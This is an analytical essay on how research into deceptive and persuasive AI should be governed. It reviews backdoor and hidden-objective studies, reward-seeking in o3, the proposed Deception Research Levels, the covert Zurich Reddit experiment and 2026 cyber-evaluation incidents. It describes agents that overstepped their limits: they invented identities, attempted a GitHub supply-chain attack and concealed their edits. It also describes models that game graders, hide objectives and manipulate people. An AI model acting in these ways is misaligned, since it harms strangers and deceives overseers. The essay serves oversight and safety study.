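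Starace and colleagues conclude that unintended deception would be even harder to remove, because researchers would not know what to look for. It may be harder to find, but Hubinger's team deliberately trained the behaviour into its models, and a habit that a model picked up by accident might be weaker. The experiment showed that safety training can fail and give a false impression of success, but it could not measure how often deceptive models arise on their own.

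### Searching for a hidden fault

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a concealed objective related to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They then tested whether four teams could find the objective without being told what it was. Three did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But a test like this works only once with the same people, because afterwards they know the answer.

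Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a test that others can repeat. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter users or try to make them emotionally attached, and others quietly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The team counted a success if any guess was right.

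The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many text openings for the model under investigation to continue. Another tool, meant to make the models more honest, lowered the figure to 22.3%. The models falsely reported faults, and the agent wasted time following these up.

The agent's success depended as much on how the team had trained the model as on which tools the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. In the hardest group, most tools did worse than plain conversation. Nobody knows which group a naturally deceptive model would resemble, and the team warns that faults trained in deliberately may be easier to find. A company that tested its tools only on the easy group would be overconfident, and wouldn't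 find out unless somebody built the hard group too.

### Measuring deception nobody trained in

Researchers can also use model organisms to check a measurement method before applying it to other models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, together with OpenAI.

Developers train many models by scoring their work with an automatic grader and reinforcing whatever scores well. A model trained this way may learn to aim for high scores instead of trying to do what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves identically to one that is trying to do what they want.

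To tell them apart, the team changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. If a model follows its grader, the two copies will behave differently.

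The team tried this on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

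These figures mean little unless the method works, so the team tested it on three model organisms, trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method could mostly tell them apart, although on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The team also tried the method on two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. One shifted by an average of 86 percentage points towards the coding style the grader supposedly preferred, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

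Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run, mostly with short programming tasks, so other models may develop differently. The o3 versions also differed from the product OpenAI released. But nobody had trained o3 to break promises for its grader, so this result ranks higher on the scale of realism than *Sleeper Agents*. The false beliefs also did not make the late version more dishonest. Before the team implanted them, it already broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table. A ban on creating deceptive models, without an exception for research, might still have stopped the experiment, since the team taught one copy that its grader rewarded finishing by any means.

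### Released models and reusable methods

Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, the training data and the software that produced them, so anyone can now download a model with a secret political loyalty. The direct danger is probably small, because the team started from models that were already public, and a chatbot that flatters people is easy to make. OpenAI had a better reason to keep its retrained version of gpt-oss private, since that model no longer refused harmful requests and could help with biological threats.

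The methods are more useful to a wrongdoer than the models are. A company or government that wanted to hide a political bias in a product would also want to stop the product from revealing it, and the released software includes a procedure for that. But the same release contains tools for finding hidden behaviours and figures on how well those tools work. Without the models, other researchers could not check those figures or test a better tool.

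### Research that ends up in training data

Language models learn from internet text, including research on deceptive AI. In 2025 Anthropic reported a clear case of this in the system card for Claude 4, the document that describes how the company tested its new models. Researchers had earlier told a model a story in which its training served the interests of a fictional chicken company, Jones Foods, and had published the resulting transcripts. About 150,000 of these transcripts ended up in the training data for Claude Opus 4.

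An early version of the new model sometimes behaved as if the story were true. In one exchange, a tester used the experiment's format for private reasoning and asked the model how it was. The model's reasoning included a reminder to put the interests of Jones Foods first, and it then gave a friendly answer. Anthropic attributed this behavior to the number of transcripts, their distinctive format, and the lack of the instructions that would have shown the story was fictional.

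Anthropic ran some small experiments and judged it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behaviour more broadly. Further training removed most of the problem, but the company could no longer rely on tests related to the original experiment, because the model had in effect already seen them. Anthropic now adds canary strings to the transcripts it publishes, which are markers that developers can search for to exclude a document from training. They only work if developers look for them.

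People also worry that models might learn bad behaviour from reading about it. In January 2025 Hu, Wright and colleagues reported, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that training a model on documents that discuss reward hacking could make it cheat more or less often, even if the documents contained no examples of cheating. They described the work as preliminary. A forum post, *consider keeping your threat models private*, concluded that describing publicly how AI might go wrong could make it more likely to happen.

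*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the idea by training four small models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. Two others learned from the same text with about 1% invented documents added, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The fourth learned from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between a good action and a harmful one. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

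| Training text | Questions that the invented documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With added documents on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had a small effect. The researchers had written an average of nearly 2,800 documents per question, yet the rate rose by only 6 points on those questions and not at all on the others. After the usual further training to make the models safe and helpful, the model trained on the bad examples chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary one. Adding the bad examples only near the end of the initial training did produce a lasting increase, so timing may be important.

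Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed news and science fiction, including mentions of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so the result does not show how much safety research contributes. The models were also far weaker than the leading ones, and each question offered only two answers.

On this evidence, keeping safety research secret would be a poor remedy. Adding good examples worked much better than removing all the discussion, and it doesn't stop anyone from publishing. Some of the good examples even described an AI system that considered the harmful action and rejected it. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that a model that learned reward hacking could start misbehaving in other ways too, and that documents breaking the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour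 prevented this. OpenAI has also taken up the question, in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*

### The Deception Research Levels

In April 2026 Starace and colleagues proposed rules for the whole field, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. They think deception research is necessary, because models already deceive without anyone training them to, and nobody can develop a defence against deception without studying it. But they know of no established framework for doing the research safely. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans certain deceptive systems from the market but exempts research.

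Their scheme rates how much harm a project could do if misused, scoring it from 1 to 4 on five dimensions. The first is how many of five ethical principles are at risk: doing good, avoiding harm, leaving people in control of their decisions, treating people fairly, and making systems that people can understand and that someone is accountable for.

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
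|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles at risk | None, or hardly any | One or two, partly | Several | All five |
| Severity | Inconvenience at most | Recoverable harm | Significant, perhaps lasting harm | Critical, irreversible or spreading harm |
| Reversibility | Immediate correction possible | Reversible with effort | Difficult to reverse | Irreversible |
| Scale | One person | Up to a small group | A community or platform | Society, or several platforms |
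| Vulnerability | General population, no targeting | General population, limited setting | May affect vulnerable people | Exploits vulnerable people |

A project's level is its highest score, because an average would hide the one serious danger. A project with four 1s and one 3 is at level 3.

Each level adds precautions to those of the levels below it. Level 1 requires ethics approval, consent from any human participants, and a record of how the deception works. This level suits a program that bluffs in a card game.

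At level 2, researchers keep the code in a separate store that logs who uses it. When they publish, they describe the method only in general terms and discuss how someone could misuse it.

At Level 3, researchers must develop ways to detect and counter the deception as they develop it, and publish these defences with any account of the attack. They must also register the project, name a person responsible for compliance, monitor the model, have a way to shut it down, and get an outside review before publication.

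Level 4 adds background checks, notice to the government and an independent security audit. Researchers have to leave critical details out of their publications and watch for misuse afterwards.

Starace and colleagues tried the scheme on eight published projects, including *Sleeper Agents*, which they scored as follows.

| Dimension | Score | Their reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Principles at risk | 3 | The model does no good, puts flaws in code on purpose, and hides this from users and safety testers |
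| Severity | 2 | Programmers can repair the flaws, though companies may trust an unsafe model |
| Reversibility | 3 | Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour |
| Scale | 3 | A hidden switch in a widely used model would affect all its users |
| Vulnerability | 2 | The people affected are ordinary users and developers |
| Level | 3 | The highest score decides |

The research models had no customers, so the scale score of 3 reflects what could happen if somebody used the method on a popular product. Switching off the original models would not reduce that danger. Of the level 3 precautions, only the outside review and the limits on publication would keep the method from spreading, and only if they applied before the paper came out.

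### Does the scheme really ignore purpose?

Starace and colleagues leave intent out of their scheme because nobody can reliably verify it, and because people who later read a published method may not share its inventor's good intentions. An honest researcher and a fraudster with the same project would therefore get the same score. The scheme uses an outcome test to choose the level and mostly a method test to set the precautions.

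But purpose still affects some of the scores. In one of the eight projects, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that the model then behaved badly in unrelated conversations too. The project scored 3 for principles at risk and no higher than 2 on the other dimensions, so that one score put it at level 3. Starace and colleagues defend the score by arguing that the mechanism exists only to cause undetected harm and has no beneficial purpose to balance this. The project did have a beneficial purpose, which was to learn how a narrow fault spreads. If the scheme ignores good purposes, it should not count the lack of one against a project.

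Ignoring purpose can also keep findings from people who need them. Another project had a model draft amendments to real bills in the US Congress that secretly benefited particular companies, then rewrite them until the benefits were harder to detect. The researchers wanted to understand how a model can mislead people without stating anything false. The project is at level 4 under the scheme, so they would have had to notify the government, get an independent audit and leave the critical details out of the paper. Some of that seems reasonable for a method that anyone could apply to real laws. But legislators' staff are among the people who most need to know how the method works, and they might get only the paper without those details.

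### Who scores, and would they agree?

Researchers would classify their own projects first, and ethics boards, conferences and funders could then check the classification. Adoption is voluntary. A team in a hurry to publish has a reason to choose a low score, particularly at the border between levels 2 and 3, where the work on detection begins.

The people who designed the scheme produced all the scores in the paper. They worked independently and compared their results, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much outside raters would agree. Two of them also found that in borderline cases they had considered whether the deception would work in the real world, which was not in the written criteria. They now recommend it as a guide for such cases.

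They also gave a 2 on every dimension to a project of their own, a computer-game character that works out what a player wants and then misleads the player, mostly with true statements. Yet they write that the method "transfers directly to any persuasion context" and has no demonstrated defence, and their description of level 3 includes deception that is "directly transferable and scalable". They argue that the character depends heavily on its game and would take a lot of work to move elsewhere. That may well be right, but an outside rater could reasonably have chosen level 3.

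Such disagreements also matter more because the highest score decides the level. Suppose a project deserves a 2 on every dimension, and a rater has a 10% chance of scoring any one dimension too high. If the mistakes are independent, the project has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being placed too high. It would be placed too low only if the rater scored all five dimensions too low. The designers accept that the rule may put some projects too high, which means extra paperwork and secrecy for some harmless research, because they consider the opposite mistake more dangerous.

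### Requiring a defence

The detection rule at level 3 is the most original part of the proposal, and the research described above partly supports it. Sheshadri and colleagues built deceptive models and tested ways to expose them in the same project, which made the models much more useful to others.

Starace and colleagues admit that the rule may require something nobody yet knows how to do. Hubinger's team found that the standard defences did not work. If level 3 demanded a successful defence, the team could not have published this warning until somebody had solved the problem. The text requires researchers only to develop detection methods and test ways of limiting the harm. It doesn't set a minimum success rate until level 4, and even there it gives no number. On a more lenient reading, a serious but failed attempt would be enough, as long as the researchers reported the failure. That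 reading is better for safety research, but it lets a careless team satisfy the rule with a token effort.

The precautions at level 2 might be more burdensome. They require a separate store with logged access and general descriptions in place of full methods, so Sheshadri and colleagues could hardly have released everything as they did. A compromise would be to give the models and software to researchers who identify themselves, but somebody would have to run that system and decide whom to admit.

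### Persuasion and accidental deception

The scheme excludes persuasion by definition. Starace and colleagues define persuasion as a system promoting a claim while operating as though the claim were true. In deception, the person accepts a false claim while the system operates as though it were not true. This definition of deception avoids the question of whether a machine has beliefs. It covers misleading people with true statements or by omission, but not ordinary mistakes.

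But the scheme therefore leaves out some manipulation. A model that frightens a lonely person into a bad decision may treat every claim it makes as true. A project involving such a model would get no level, even if it did more harm than a bluffing poker program, which gets level 1.

The definition is also harder to apply to language models than the designers suggest. They argue that there are few doubtful cases because the developer decides what an algorithm operates on. That is true of a poker program, which stores its own cards. But the developer of a language model does not write down what the model treats as true, and has to find out by testing. The researchers did this when they asked a customer-service model about the refund policy before checking whether it lied. On a matter of opinion, such as whether a tax is fair, there may be no true answer to check.

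Unplanned deception is a larger gap. Meta intended Cicero, its AI system for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, to be largely honest, and trained it on truthful examples of dialogue. But Cicero also filtered out messages that would reveal hostile plans, so it could sound cooperative while preparing to attack. Starace and colleagues put Cicero at level 2, but concede that their scheme would not have flagged the project at the start, because nobody planned or expected the deception.

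A reviewer would not have applied the scheme to o3 either, because its training plan would have looked like a project to make a model better at reasoning and coding. The description of level 3 does mention deceptive behaviour that "may emerge unpredictably". If that phrase applied to ordinary training, the scheme would cover most advanced models and become a rule for the whole industry rather than just for deception researchers.

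A narrower solution would be to reclassify a project as soon as a test finds deception, much as the 2026 pathogen policy requires scientists to stop and report an unexpected dangerous result within 24 hours. Starace and colleagues want researchers to use the scheme before, during and after a project, but they have not settled what should trigger a new classification or who should start one.

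## Persuasion experiments on people

The Deception Research Levels leave out persuasion, but researchers who test persuasion on people must already follow older rules for all experiments on human beings. These rules mainly apply to a study's methods. They govern what researchers tell participants before and after the study, and good intentions do not exempt researchers from them. Teams at the University of Zurich, the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind have all measured how far a language model can change people's minds, but they treated their participants very differently.

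### Consent, deception and debriefing

Researchers must normally tell people what an experiment involves and get their agreement before it starts. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst explained that study participants provide a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks.

People who know what a psychology experiment measures may behave differently, which can spoil the results. Ethics committees therefore allow some deception if the researchers reveal it afterwards in a debriefing. In the United States, a committee can also waive consent for a low-risk study that would otherwise be impracticable. A study's purpose has some influence on these exceptions, because committees usually consider it.

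People can also agree to deception in advance. Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, asks its members whether they would take part in experiments that might deceive them. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* reports that 87% have said yes. Many answered months before taking part in an experiment, so they are unlikely to be thinking about their answer during it. Researchers must still disclose the deception at the end.

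These rules allow some uncomfortable research. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a model argue for conspiracy theories. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and the researchers did not hide that participants were talking to an AI. Everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving.

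### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a point called a delta. The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments there (1,783, according to The Decoder) without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit.

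The team described its method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For the first, the models saw only the post. For the second, they also received the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third came from a model the team had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a delay. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

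Several invented identities passed that check. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers may have been checking for offensive or dangerous text, which a calm, well-argued false story about being raped might not contain. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

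The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the replies based only on the post 17%, and those in the forum's own style 9%. Human replies earned a delta about 3% of the time. The human average includes people who made little effort, but the personalised AI also did better than about 98% of the forum's most successful debaters.

The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because users had deleted the others. If people whose minds had changed were more or less likely to delete their posts, the percentages could be wrong. The gap between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error, so profiling people without their knowledge, one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, may not have made the comments more persuasive.

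### What the ethics committee could do

The researchers had a respectable purpose. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they applied to their faculty's ethics committee in April 2024 with a four-part project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. One part was to take place in online forums. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

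The team ran the experiment without telling the participants and broke the forum's rules. It could do this because the committee's advice was not legally binding. According to the moderators, the team also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

The committee's weakness probably comes from a purpose test in Swiss law. The Human Research Act covers research into human diseases or the structure and function of the body. Whether it applies depends on a project's aim, not its methods, according to the University of Zurich's guide for applicants to the committee, *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025). A study of political persuasion has neither aim. If the team had held similar conversations to learn about depression, the law would have applied, even though the people on the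 forum would have been no worse off.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. Before telling the forum on 26 April, the moderators complained to the university, asking it to apologise, advise against publication and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The committee's chair replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that the committee would review such studies more strictly. The university still defended publication, saying that the results were important and "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal".

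Other researchers disagreed. Amy Bruckman of Georgia Tech, who has studied online communities for over twenty years, called the experiment the worst internet-research ethics violation she had ever seen, and The Atlantic used her words as the title of its article, *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer announced formal legal demands. Within days of the disclosure, the researchers who ran the experiment apologised, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

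The university and its critics were partly concerned with different risks. The university considered the risk to each person who had read a comment, which may have been small. The moderators also worried about the forum, which depends on people believing that they are arguing with other people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University laboratory, asked whether users could still trust that they were. Consent from each poster would not have solved this, because thousands of others read the same discussions. A committee reviewing such research would have to ask the community's representatives as well. The moderators said they often help researchers but would have refused this request.

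Withholding the paper did little to contain the information. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft after the researchers withdrew public access, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) has since analysed the comments. But the moderators also opposed publication because it would give researchers more incentive to experiment on communities secretly, and withholding the paper may still reduce that incentive.

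### Making models more persuasive on purpose

The UK study followed the rules on consent, but it looks more like gain-of-function research. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made several models more persuasive in order to learn what makes a model persuasive. The team included staff of the AI Security Institute, and *Science* published the study in December 2025.

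The team recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific. A consent form told them that they might talk to an AI model. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked with one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them of one of 707 positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated the statements again and received a debriefing. A model's effect is the difference between the final opinions of the people it tried to persuade and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

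To make the models more persuasive, the team collected 56,283 persuasive conversations and measurements of how much each person's opinion changed. It used this data to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one.

For two open-weight models, this added an average of 2.3 points. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far more expensive model. Commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, gained only about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference. The study found that further training could raise persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

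Prompting also made the model more persuasive. The team tried several strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values, and the most effective was telling the model to give plenty of facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point, which is consistent with the small difference in the Zurich results.

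The models' claims were often wrong. An AI model with web access checked more than 466,000 claims across all conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The share of accurate claims fell in the most persuasive models when their instructions asked for facts and evidence, as the table shows.

| Model | Told to give facts and evidence | Told to use another strategy |
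|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The reward model also made the open-weight models slightly less accurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved opinions by 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying. When the team told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may make false claims because they run out of reliable facts when they have to produce many.

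Even so, the experiment exposed tens of thousands of people to political claims, roughly a fifth of which were inaccurate. Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT and a review board at AISI had approved it. When the team contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained, although the team had debriefed them. Debriefing therefore does not necessarily return people to their earlier opinions. That is not harmful in itself, since some of the arguments were presumably good, but it is a reason to correct specific falsehoods, as the conspiracy researchers did.

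### Measuring manipulation with invented products

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3 Pro when it was told to manipulate people with the same model when it was given only a hidden goal. They also tested whether people would act on their new opinions.

The team could not ethically let a model talk people into bad investments or useless pills, so it invented the investment funds, food supplements and campaign groups in its nine experiments. Participants believed, for instance, that they could give part of a guaranteed bonus to a campaign group or spend it on a trial of a supplement. They were not allowed to leave the browser window, because they could have found out that none of these existed. At the end they watched a video and read an explanation of the deception, then had to take a quiz on it. DeepMind's internal ethics committee, chaired by independent academics,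 supervised the work.

When instructed to manipulate, the model used at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises, in 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations. When given only a goal and told not to deceive, it still did so in 8.8%. The team regards attempts to manipulate as harmful even when they fail, whereas the EU's ban on manipulative AI applies only where significant harm results or is likely.

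The model changed the most minds about finance and the fewest about health. On health, the version without manipulative instructions did worse on one measure than the information cards. People were less likely to change their views when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the differences.

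Replacing people with simulated participants could avoid the ethical problem, but it may change the results. When the team counted tactics this way, the model used more of them on simulated participants than on real people. Results from real people in India also diverged from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test on one population can therefore be a poor guide to another, and a simulation may not match any of them.

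### Do volunteers behave like real targets?

The Zurich researchers argued that studies with consent cannot measure the real danger. Participants in such studies are usually paid and know they are being observed, while a real propagandist would not tell people about the attempt to persuade them. The team wrote on Reddit that "an unaware setting was necessary" to test persuasion in realistic conditions.

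*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* provides some evidence for this view. In this German experiment, an AI made people feel closer to it than a human partner did, but only if they thought it was human. A study that tells everyone they are talking to an AI could therefore miss part of the effect. But the researchers concealed one fact from volunteers who had signed a consent form, which is much less serious than experimenting on strangers without their consent.

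Other results suggest that hiding the fact that a chatbot is an AI sometimes makes little difference. In an experiment with 955 people, conversations with GPT-4o weakened belief in conspiracy theories and other dubious ideas whether or not people recognised it as an AI, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes a similar experiment in which some participants were told that the chatbot was human. The researchers included only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception.

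Studies with consent may also exaggerate how much AI influences people in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and doubt that many people would choose to have a long political discussion with an AI outside a survey. Someone scrolling through a website can ignore a model's arguments after one sentence. So studies of volunteers could overstate or understate a model's influence on real targets, and a secret experiment on one forum cannot settle which.

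The Reddit setting was not typical either, because people on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their opinions, which makes them easier to persuade than most voters. A delta records that someone reconsidered because of an argument, but the team did not report whether the new opinion lasted. The UK study measured this better because it included a follow-up after a month.

The Zurich team's main finding was that AI can be more persuasive than most people. Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas told The Atlantic that laboratory studies had already pointed to this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later compared AI with competitive debaters, including four world champions. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That approach deceives nobody, but it cannot show whether the person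 who wrote a post would have changed their mind.

Testing whether a community would notice AI accounts does seem to need an unsuspecting audience. The Zurich team reported that no user had ever suspected AI. But Reddit told Research Live that it had found most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, so the team's report gave an incomplete picture of how easily bots blend in. Researchers could study this more openly by asking a forum's members to accept occasional hidden AI comments over several months, followed by full disclosure. The people who agreed would not be typical, and some would be on their guard, but the same is true of most volunteers. Gilbert, with Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias, defended open public-interest experiments in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, while calling the Zurich study unethical.

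### What a manipulator could use

Consent rules protect the people in an experiment but do little for those a propagandist might later target with the published method. The recombinant DNA rules had a similar gap, since they covered accidents but not misuse. Consent rules also assume that somebody planned to involve people. In a 2026 cyber test, AI agents deceived real people even though nobody had planned to involve them.

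The study by Hackenburg and colleagues had better ethics than the Zurich draft, but it is probably more useful to a manipulator. The Zurich draft describes how to choose replies and adapt them to a forum, but the adapted replies did worse than ordinary ones. Hackenburg and colleagues showed how to train a cheap model to be as persuasive as an expensive one. They also showed which strategy works best and found that collecting personal data is hardly worth the effort. They warned that people with few resources could use such training to build persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models, but they made all their code and replication materials public.

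Publishing the results was reasonable. Anyone can tell a model to use plenty of facts, and would soon discover that this makes it more persuasive. Developers and election officials can check claims, so they benefit from knowing that a persuasive model is likely to make many and get a lot of them wrong. The finding on personal data also helps governments decide which threats to worry about.

The case for releasing everything is weaker. Choosing among replies with a reward model is a common technique, so releasing the code reveals little. The large set of conversations with measured changes of opinion is harder to obtain, because producing it took thousands of paid participants. A reward model trained on those conversations would spare a propagandist that expense. As with models trained to deceive, a team could publish its results and analysis code but give the reward model and the conversations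 only to researchers who identify themselves.

Akbulut and colleagues also released their materials, and their results suggest that others need to repeat the tests in other countries and on other products. The instructions for manipulation add little to the danger, since the model was often just as effective without them. The correlations between particular tactics and changes of opinion would interest a manipulator more, but they come from conversations about public policy with one model. Appeals to fear, the most obvious tactic, were linked to failure.

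## Cyber evaluations that reached real targets in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into companies' systems and lied to strangers during tests of hacking ability, which, unlike persuasion studies, are not supposed to involve outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed such incidents between 21 July and 4 August.

AISI's incident is the most useful one for thinking about restrictions because the institute's purpose was clearly defensive and it had deliberately chosen the riskiest settings.

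### A routine test at the UK institute

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new practice network with one it already used, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In each run, an AI agent worked by itself through many steps to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

The agents had access to the open internet, partly to download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour. Developers let AISI do this as a trusted tester, but do not let ordinary customers do it. Both settings are forms of elicitation and were common practice among testers.

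Most of the runs went as planned, but between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs out of 43 is about one in five, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and telling them how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts.

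In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that other people will install. It proposed a malicious change to a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also wrote to people directly, trying to get them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code.

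The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says some actions had limited effects. It also admits that only people's vigilance stopped several attempts that came close to succeeding.

AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when data began leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within about an hour. By then the behaviour had occurred intermittently for up to three days.

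The maintainer had in effect been the subject of a deception experiment without consent. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted, which was about as close to a debriefing as possible.

### Why the agents did it

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to finish the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, but they kept looking for ways to finish it, and some of the ways they found involved lying to people.

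Mistakes in the test made this more likely. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But some agents behaved this way even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models whose developers had trained them to behave well. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so it relied on general security checks that detected the traffic afterwards. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider soon enough as they improved.

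That last admission matters for any rule based on what researchers can foresee. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Inventing people to deceive a stranger is much more serious than cheating on a test, and AISI says it did not anticipate anything so severe. Still, a reviewer who knew that the agents cheated and had access to the whole internet could reasonably have asked what they might try.

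In August, AISI could not say whether the agents had known that their targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied this question in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. Honest confusion about a badly labelled test therefore does not fully explain the attacks.

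### No agent escaped

AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. The agents did not try to escape, and they reached the outside world through a connection that AISI had given them.

This is true but not very reassuring, because the sandbox protected AISI from the agents and did little to protect anyone else. Under a rule that only prohibited escapes, nothing that happened would have counted as a violation.

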